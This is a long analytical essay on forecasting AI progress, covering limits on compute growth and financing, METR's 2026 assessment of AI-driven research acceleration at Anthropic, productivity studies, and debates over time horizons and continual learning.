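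Growth in computing capacity shows some signs of slowing. According to Epoch AI, sales of new capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI also sees hints of a further slowdown, which could be a lull before Nvidia's next chips. By its count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis now holds the record, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If nobody opens a larger site before then, the doubling time will lengthen to about 11 months.

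### Data, latency and the length of training runs

The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the indexed web has around 500 trillion, or roughly 30 times as many. Training is most efficient when the model and its data grow in proportion, so 30 times the data would go with a model 30 times larger and about 900 times the compute. That training run would use roughly 8e28 floating-point operations, a little short of the 2030 target. Images and video could perhaps triple the supply of data.

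When a program can check answers, developers can also have models write training data by generating many answers and keeping the correct ones. Epoch AI estimated that generating the data would take about as much compute as training on it. If compute is growing fourfold a year, doubling the compute needed for a run delays a developer by only six months. The success of reasoning models since 2024 has made this approach more credible. Data could still run short for skills that are hard to check automatically.

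Latency is a more distant limit. A model processes its training data in batches, and each batch must pass through the model's layers in order before the next can start. A training run of fixed length therefore has time for a limited number of batches, and making them larger helps only up to a point. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for this limit is 15 times the 2030 target.

A nearer limit is the length of training runs. Run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year and accounted for around a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Past about nine months, a developer does better to wait and start later with improved chips and algorithms. Epoch AI expects runs to reach that length around 2027, give or take two years. If runs then stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold. In a 2025 podcast with her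 Epoch AI colleague Jaime Sevilla, Yafah Edelman estimated that it would fall to between 2.5-fold and threefold. She also thought growth had probably already dropped below fivefold, though the two disagreed about this at first. She still expected a run of 1e29 FLOP by 2030. Developers could make up the difference by using whole clusters for a single run, which they rarely do now.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

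Reinforcement learning started with little compute, so its rapid growth may end years before growth in total compute slows. Suppose it uses 1% of a developer's training compute, and the total grows fivefold a year. If the developer increases reinforcement learning compute fiftyfold a year, it will make up 10% of the total after one year and all of it after two. From then on, it can grow only fivefold a year. Models will keep the gains they have already made, but they will lose the extra speed of improvement that came from the faster growth.

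It isn't clear how much of this phase remains. Grok 4 was Grok 3 with more reinforcement learning, and Edelman believed that the added training took less compute than Grok 3's original training. Developers rarely publish how they divide compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits of scaling, also raises the possibility that reasoning training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. If so, the gains from reasoning training would run out unless pre-training kept improving too. The original proofs that models produced in 2026 make that possibility harder to believe, at least for mathematics.

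Inference compute can rise even faster, since a developer can make a model run ten times longer on each answer by changing a setting. But each answer then costs about ten times as much, and the developer needs more chips to produce the same number of answers. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The remaining factor of about 1.8 came from systems better suited to running agents. In May, Epoch AI found that demand for model output was growing much faster than supply, and rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% in 2026.

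Heavy use of models therefore competes with training for compute. If a developer raised inference from a third of its compute to two thirds, it would halve what was left for training and experiments. That would set progress back by about six months if compute grows fourfold a year. Epoch AI expects training and inference to grow together, because better models attract more use and more revenue. That seems right over several years, though a developer short of chips could easily postpone a training run to keep its customers.

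### How long can spending keep rising?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend between $720 and $740 billion over the full year, up from the roughly $640 billion planned in January. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October, but it blamed other companies for delivering capacity late, which is a supply problem. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre operators will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Chip performance per dollar improves about 49% a year, so spending that much would probably keep new computing capacity growing at close to its recent rate for another year.

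Leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's grew about threefold. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and calculated that at those rates their share would reach about 80% within five years. If the world's compute grew closer to 2.6-fold a year, they would reach that share in a little over three years, in early 2029. After that, their compute can't grow faster than the total supply.

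Fourfold growth would then require total spending to rise about 2.7-fold every year. Spending would go from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.7 trillion in 2028 and more than $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks growth like that is feasible only if AI has started to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

### The financial strain of autumn 2026

The companies' own cash no longer covers the spending. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after investment in the third quarter of 2025, and a year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times. They are borrowing the rest. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the largest operators' AI-related bonds will exceed $305 billion this year, more than double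 last year's total and around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

Investors have become nervous. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell into a correction, and the main index of chip shares dropped as much as 11.2% during the day. By 25 November the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, yielded almost 18%, and the cost of insuring against default by Oracle, Alphabet and SpaceX had reached record levels, according to Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

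The next day the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI financing was increasingly "complex, circular and opaque", which made trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. Some private credit funds had become choosier about data-centre deals, and the Bank warned that lower expectations of AI revenue could strain the operators' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments (Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*). But the Bank found that the damage had so far barely spread to other markets. None of this amounts to a funding squeeze for the leading developers yet, though CoreWeave and its smaller rivals may already be in one.

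A funding squeeze would take time to affect AI models. Lenders would first raise rates or turn away the weakest borrowers, which takes weeks. Those borrowers would then postpone data centres they had not begun, and the large operators would cut their plans at the next quarterly results. Companies would probably finish most sites already under construction, because they could not recover much of the money. A gigawatt-scale site takes about 2.1 years to build, so cancelling one leaves a gap in computing capacity around two years later. Training a model on the missing chips would have taken another three to six months, and preparing it for release some months more. It could therefore take two and a half to three years for a cancelled site to result in a weaker model.

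Cuts to chip orders would take effect faster. Operators install chips within about three months of delivery, so leaving finished buildings half empty could slow model progress within about a year. A developer that couldn't pay its rent would lose compute even sooner, although the chips would keep running for the next renter. A squeeze that began this winter would therefore have little effect on the models of 2027 and much more on those of 2028 and 2029. Safety planners shouldn't count on it to give them more time next year.

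### What slower growth in compute would do

If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, or about 1.18 orders of magnitude (log₁₀ 15). If training compute grows only twofold a year while algorithms improve at the same rate, effective compute grows sixfold a year, or about 0.78 orders of magnitude (log₁₀ 6), about two thirds as many.

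The slowdown is larger in Whitfill and colleagues' model, where algorithmic progress slows along with compute because researchers have fewer chips to experiment on. The pace then falls to 43% (log 2 / log 5) of its earlier rate. The table shows both cases and includes a row for flat spending, where compute grows only as fast as chips improve.

| Growth in compute | Gain if algorithms keep their pace | Gain if algorithms slow with compute |
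|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 1.18 orders of magnitude a year | 1.18 |
| 2x a year | 0.78 (66% of the old pace) | 0.51 (43%) |
| 1.5x a year | 0.65 (56%) | 0.30 (25%) |

Assuming capability keeps its present relation to effective compute, a time horizon that now doubles every four months would double every six months if growth in effective compute slowed to 66% of its current pace, and every nine months if it slowed to 43%. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a work month would then take about 12 or 19 months instead of eight. Even if the slowdown started today, the horizon would reach a work month by the summer of 2028 at the latest, instead of the summer of 2027.

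A slowdown in compute growth would delay later milestones much more. It wouldn't affect capabilities that models had already reached, but even one just out of reach when the slowdown starts could be years late. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own 2025 projections of its spending, in which growth in compute slows after about 2028, and assumed the older seven-month doubling time. They projected that models would complete month-long tasks with 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% success seven years later than if the trend continued.

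### Why so many forecasts turn on 2030

Several sources of growth in compute can be used only once. Developers can lengthen training runs to nine months, take over most of the world's AI chips, and raise spending from a tiny share of the economy to a few per cent of it. These sources should largely run out between 2027 and 2030, even if no company or government deliberately slows AI. After that, compute can grow only about as fast as chips improve and the economy expands, unless AI has changed either rate by then.

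This is why many analysts expect either a breakthrough or a slowdown around 2030. If models become good enough to speed up AI research or economic growth in time, they can help pay for further scaling or make it less necessary. If they don't, progress would slow considerably, though Epoch AI doesn't expect it to stop, since even flat spending would add chips every year and the chips would keep getting better. *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic and projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that rate, another stretch of scaling like the six years after ChatGPT's launch would take 20 to 25 years. A dangerous capability that is still missing in 2030 could therefore arrive much later than today's trends imply.

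## Testing whether AI is speeding up its own development

Growth in compute will probably slow by the end of the decade, but recursive self-improvement could keep AI progress at its current pace or speed it up. Dangerous capabilities could then arrive well before compute runs short. For a long time, the main evidence on whether AI was speeding up its own development was what employees of AI companies said about their own productivity. In November 2026, METR published the results of a long study inside Anthropic.

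### What METR found at Anthropic

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a bottleneck was likely to stop it. They published their answers in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

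Anthropic gave METR broad access. METR's list of what it received, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how quickly training methods had improved, compute figures for many kinds of training, headcounts, code output, staff surveys and about 15 interviews with key people. Two Anthropic specialists in measuring research speed also met with the METR team frequently. Anthropic kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and withheld a few other items.

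The main published measurement is a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 in the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

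Based on the rest of the evidence as well, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. That range is wider than the confidence interval, which covers the statistical noise around the fitted lines, because METR also allowed for doubts about what the index measures.

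METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Luisa Rodriguez, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, explains the parts of the reasoning METR could share. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A hiring spree, a large new dataset or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think any of them could have kept it going for a year. The timing also fits, because Claude became able to write code by itself for hours around when the acceleration began. Anthropic's researchers also described specific ways AI helped them, such as trying ten ideas at once to see which worked.

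An argument by elimination can fail if it overlooks an alternative explanation. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster pace began. The 80% figure applies to October 2026, and METR is very uncertain about it.

On the third question, METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would stop progress in the next 12 months. Its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, so it isn't confident in this conclusion either.

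Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, which they did. It concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

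METR depends on AI companies for this kind of access, which is a reason for some caution. It takes no payment for the work, but the companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR still contradicted Anthropic, finding that the company's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration.

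### Other explanations for the steeper line

The philosopher Toby Ord offered what Rodriguez considers the strongest criticism of the AECI result. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If we allow for that jump, the rest of the line rises only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in a similar way, leaving out the smaller Sonnet models. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the data well.

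Whether progress came from a jump or a steeper slope matters for forecasting, because Anthropic can't repeat the jump until it trains a much larger model again, while a steeper slope adds further gains every month.

Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's running thread on the forum LessWrong, responded to METR's finding soon after it appeared. It argues that the 2024 speed-up at the frontier was a change in OpenAI's models, which led the field at the time. Anthropic's models show no speed-up in 2024 but show one of about the same size in late 2025. Perhaps each company sped up once, when it scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic did so later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to help from coding agents, because agents weren't good enough in 2024.

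The public scores so far could reflect a late boost from reinforcement learning or gains from AI doing research, and they can't easily show which. In 2027, a boost from reinforcement learning should fade, while gains from AI doing research should hold up or grow.

METR accepts that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when measured against other companies' models rather than its own past ones. But the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who expected to cast doubt on the result, was convinced after testing it on public data. METR also repeated its analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks and with some models left out, and nearly every version gave a figure of around two. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out that the scores were the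 part of the evidence that Anthropic let METR publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

The public evidence supports an acceleration of between 1.4 and 2 times. The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration depends largely on METR's assertion.

Like the public index, the AECI is biased towards tasks that a program can mark, but it can also understate progress. METR notes that models' mathematics scores haven't accelerated much, even though models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

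### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers much more than twofold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) roughly estimated how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

She starts from effective compute. Call the share of its past growth that came from software, meaning algorithms and training methods, s. If hardware keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total requires software to supply its old share plus all of the extra growth:

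> required software speed-up = (s + 1) / s

The required speed-up is 2.5 if the share s is two thirds, and 3 if it is one half. 80,000 Hours' estimated growth rates imply that s is about 44% (log 3 / log 12), which raises the required speed-up to 3.3. The calculation also assumes that points on the capability index track the logarithm of effective compute. If Anthropic has found ways to get more points from the same effective compute, the estimate of how much faster its software research has become will be wrong.

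The second step goes from software to people. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so their labour is only one input. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power:

> pace of software progress ∝ labour^a × (experiment compute)^(1−a)

If labour and experiment compute matter equally, a is one half. With experiment compute held fixed, the pace then rises with the square root of labour, so going 2.5 to 3 times as fast takes 6 to 9 times the labour. Because METR's figure is uncertain and AI may not account for all of the software speed-up, Cotra uses a wider range of 2 to 3 times, which takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

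The required speedup depends heavily on a. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, has suggested 0.55 for a similar formula, which would mean researchers had to work 5 to 7 times as fast, rather than 6 to 9. If labour mattered much less than compute, with a at 0.3, they would have to work 21 to 39 times as fast. That is hard to believe, so someone who thinks research depends mostly on compute has reason to doubt either that progress has doubled or that AI is the main cause. A company that had given its researchers much more experiment compute than the old trend would predict would need less help from AI.

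Cotra's third step allows for diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and faster progress uses them up sooner. Before AI was much help, hiring and growing compute were enough to offset this. At the faster pace, the problems get harder more quickly, but the human workforce grows about as fast as before. AI's uplift, which is how much more a person or team achieves with AI than without it, therefore has to keep rising to make up the difference. Suppose the faster pace has given Anthropic one extra doubling of efficiency, and each doubling makes the next gain 20% harder. Labour then has to be 1.2² = 1.44 times as high, and the range of 4 to 9 becomes about 6 to 13. These inputs are invented, but they show how Cotra can get to her rough figure of 10, which she calls very uncertain.

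The starting figure matters most. This table repeats the first two steps for different values of the overall acceleration, assuming that AI is the only cause and making no allowance for diminishing returns.

| Overall pace of progress | Software speed-up | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (low end of METR's range) | 1.5–1.6x | 2–3x |
| 1.4x (Ord's reading) | 1.6–1.8x | 3x |
| 1.8x (80% of METR's acceleration) | 2.2–2.6x | 5–7x |
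| 2x (METR's central estimate) | 2.5–3x | 6–9x |
| 3x (high end of METR's range) | 4–5x | 16–25x |

Cotra uses "an uplift of 10" to mean that researchers get as much done in a day as they otherwise would in ten, because everything they do goes ten times faster. Researchers call this serial uplift. Turning each researcher into a team of ten would achieve less, because ten people get in each other's way. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have got the same effect by hiring any number of people.

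### Comparing that with evidence on productivity

Anthropic's employees report an uplift about as large as Cotra calculated. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

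Greenblatt had already questioned a much lower figure, the fourfold gain Anthropic reported from its staff survey in April 2026. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he wrote that, taken literally, this would mean the company valued having its AI as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, in meetings as well as in coding. He thought that very unlikely at the time.

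Surveys like these can mislead in either direction. In February 2026, Anthropic used one to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) agreed that the model posed very little risk of this kind but thought the survey was poor evidence for it, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing reply as a "no".

METR's own research gives it reason to distrust self-reports. In the first half of 2025, it ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. According to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. With AI, they actually took 19% longer. Experts in economics and machine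 learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

The trial showed that developers can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. It is weak evidence of how much AI helps now, because the tools have improved greatly since then.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original group took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because the experiment was missing some of the work where AI would help most. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One developer said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the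 pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people pickier. Participants who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR therefore thinks the results probably understate the true speed-up. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, which will make the bias worse. METR is considering paying participants more, running shorter and more intense experiments, and assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. For now there is no reliable randomised estimate of the speed-up from recent models, least of all for researchers at a leading lab.

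In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked technical workers about both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times the value. That gap is a good reason not to use self-reported speedups unadjusted in a model of research progress.

#### What code volume implies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

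Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worked out what an eightfold increase in code output might mean for research output. He assumed that a researcher spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps only with coding, and that coding and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function. Under these assumptions, research output grows with the square root of code output, so it would rise to about 2.8 times its previous level (√8 ≈ 2.8).

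To test whether extra code adds little without good ideas and careful analysis, Kwa varied how easily coding and other research work can replace each other. The estimated uplift stayed between about 2.75 and 3.1 across most of the plausible range. If the two replace each other poorly, researchers would put most of their time into the work that AI can't do, so they would produce eight times the code only if AI had made coding more than 20 times faster. That would free a lot of time for everything else. If they replace each other easily, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up would explain the same output.

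The quality of the code is a bigger problem. AI may write more lines to do the same job, or people may use it for software nobody needed. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate was rough. Correcting for that, and for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers Kwa's figure to about 2, though his central estimate is 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush thinks the real increase in useful code may be closer to 2.5 times than 8. An increase of 2.5 times would lower Kwa's figure to about 1.6, the square root of 2.5.

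Applying Cotra's steps in reverse to Kwa's estimate gives the effect on overall progress. A labour uplift of 2.5 times in spring 2026 speeds up software progress by √2.5, or about 1.6 times, and total progress by 1.3 to 1.4 times. This matches the low end of METR's range and Ord's reading of the scores. For the last quarter of 2025, when code output per person was only 2.5 times its old level, the same method gives a total speedup of less than 1.2 times. AI can't have doubled Anthropic's pace at that point, so something else must have steepened the line at first, as METR suspects.

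What happened between spring and October is harder to determine. Staff reported that their uplift doubled in the few months after Mythos 5. If they exaggerate by about the same factor each time, the true uplift might have gone from 2.5 to 5, which would make overall progress 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast. That is close to what METR attributes to AI. I wouldn't put much weight on a calculation based on Slack polls, but it shows that METR's conclusion doesn't depend on the figure of 12 being accurate.

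### When acceleration sustains itself

Even if AI progress has doubled in pace once, it may not keep accelerating. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, but each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating by itself only if each improvement speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next.

Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes research 60% faster and the next doubling 40% harder. Each doubling then takes seven eighths (1.4/1.6) as long as the one before. If the first takes eight months, the second takes seven and the third about six, and the doublings keep getting shorter until something else limits progress. If we swap the two percentages, each doubling takes about 14% longer than the one before. AI is still speeding up research in that case, but progress slows unless developers add more compute or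 people.

The need for compute to run experiments makes it harder for AI to offset the rising difficulty of research. If research speed rises only with the square root of labour, offsetting a 40% increase in difficulty takes about twice the labour (1.4² ≈ 2). If difficulty rises that much with each doubling of efficiency, AI would have to double the uplift it gives researchers each time to keep the pace steady.

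The limit could also be stricter than a square root. Under a formula in which labour and compute are poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity of substitution of one half, with equal weights), even unlimited labour can only double the pace of software progress while experiment compute stays the same. Total progress could then never exceed 1.5 to 1.7 times its old pace. METR's figures imply that AI alone has already brought it to about 1.8 times. Either METR has overestimated AI's contribution, or experiment compute does not yet limit progress that tightly. AI may itself be loosening the limit, for instance by catching bugs before an expensive run starts.

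AI development may accelerate further because AI's role in it is still growing. Most of the gain at Anthropic so far comes from AI assisting people, who still have to choose the experiments and read the results. But Rodriguez reports that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. If that share keeps rising, human attention will limit the work less. METR also saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased again. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

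It is very uncertain whether that condition holds. METR's finding that progress has doubled does not establish it, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that would help outsiders judge. Growing compute also makes the test harder to interpret. Kwa calculates that tripling compute every year raises research input by about 1.6 times a year even with no further help from AI. Progress could therefore keep accelerating for a while because of new chips, then slow when spending levels off.

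The 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported for time horizons in November already includes a year of faster progress, so planners who halved it because of METR's finding would count much of the same acceleration twice. It is still unclear whether the doubling time will change from here. The table starts from 3.6 months and applies the ratios from the example above to the time horizon.

| Each doubling takes | Two doublings | Ten doublings |
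|---|---|---|
| Seven eighths as long as the last | 6.8 months | 21 months |
| As long as the last | 7.2 months | 36 months |
| Eight sevenths as long as the last | 7.7 months | 71 months |

Two doublings would take the best models from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take about a month. The dates for this in the three cases are within a month of each other, so work on a safeguard due in 2027 would need to start at about the same time in all three. For a capability ten doublings away, the dates are more than four years apart.

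## Weighing the case that gains will stall or matter less

Forecasts built on time horizons assume that a model that finishes longer tasks in tests can also do longer real-world tasks. In November 2026 the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam disputed this in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He thinks the best-known charts badly exaggerate what models can do outside a test, though he expects AI to keep improving. Two months earlier, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he had predicted very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology and admitted that forecasters kept underestimating AI.

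### The gap between tests and work

His evidence comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's researchers use AI agents, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

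From data like these, Naam estimates the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart. He then uses the models' ECI scores to estimate the horizons they should have on METR's tests. This gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times his first estimates.

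A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate. If real work improved as fast as test scores, it would stay that far behind. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than predicted by either METR's trend or *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of runaway AI progress written by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

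OpenAI's percentages allow a rough check. The curve that METR fits has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the steepness, and OpenAI's two ranges of task length are enough to solve for both. Treating the ranges as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
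| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Naam is right about the 80% horizon, which barely moved. But the 50% horizon grew by a factor of more than two and a half in seven months, only a little slower than on METR's tests. Agents got much better at long tasks while still failing at many short ones. The calculation is crude, especially for the 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the shortest tasks in the data.

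In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that reliability is the main problem with generative AI. That is a good objection if a company wants to hand over work without checking it, but not if an attacker can retry.

Part of the gap comes from how the two sides measure human time. METR times people who are new to each task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If experts were ten times faster, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. The rest probably reflects how messy real work is. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) points out that workplace tasks are often tied to other tasks, involve other people, and have changing goals. When METR scored its original tasks for messiness on a 16-point scale, the average was 3.2 and none exceeded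 8, according to Second Thoughts. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found little sign of slower progress on its somewhat messier tasks, but could not rule it out for real software jobs.

OpenAI's figures have faults too. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. This could distort the trend in either direction, because the success rate rises when researchers stop delegating tasks that agents do badly and falls when they trust agents with harder and vaguer ones. In its first report on the subject, in September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out sessions with an uncertain result. Over half of the successful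 four-to-eight-hour tasks in that data needed a person to step in at least once.

The averages also describe the agents that researchers use every day, which may be weaker than the best internal model. METR's public chart has a similar limitation. It covers only publicly available models, as CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* notes.

The researchers value these agents far more than you would expect from a 16-minute horizon. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. When asked what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, they gave a median answer of 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. People misjudge their own gains from AI, as METR's trial of experienced developers showed, but only a very large error would explain these answers.

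OpenAI's data are a better guide to the speed of AI research than the benchmarks, and they show fast but uneven improvement. Hacking is closer to METR's test conditions, because an intruder usually starts with no inside knowledge of the network, has a clear goal, and can tell whether an attempt worked. I would not use Naam's chart to justify a longer schedule for cyber safety work.

### Learning on the job

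In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thinks the trouble lies in how developers train models. They add skills one at a time by setting tasks with checkable outcomes, and an industry now builds practice environments for things like web browsing and financial modelling in Excel. Patel argues that most jobs depend on skills too local for anyone to build such an environment. He describes a dinner where a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel's point is that a human assistant does not need a special training programme for each small task, such as learning how one laboratory prepares its slides.

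People pick up such things as they go, an ability researchers call continual learning. A language model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, stay fixed while people use it. Developers can't simply keep adjusting them, because new learning overwrites old knowledge, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains.

Patel presents this as a dilemma for anyone who expects human-level AI soon. Either models will soon learn on the job, in which case the companies are wasting money teaching them Excel, or they won't, in which case AGI is not close. The first option is weak, because a company that expected models to learn on the job in two years would still want to sell Excel skills in the meantime. Patel himself grants that it makes sense to train common skills once and share them across every copy of a model.

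Other prominent researchers share Patel's doubts about the current method. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him about continual learning and says AI has returned to an "age of research" after five years of scaling. Yann LeCun said before leaving Meta in 2025 that scaling language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI. But Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence in July 2026 that scaling was about to stop working. These researchers are also arguing about human-level AI in general, which is much harder to reach than any single dangerous capability, and Patel expects even human-level AI within a decade or two.

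The developers' main answer is that models may not need to change their weights to learn on the job. A model can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, so if six months of work experience fitted there, it could draw on all of it. Amodei said in August 2025 that he thought continual learning was easier than it seemed, and his Anthropic colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel still treated the problem as unsolved in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* in June 2026.

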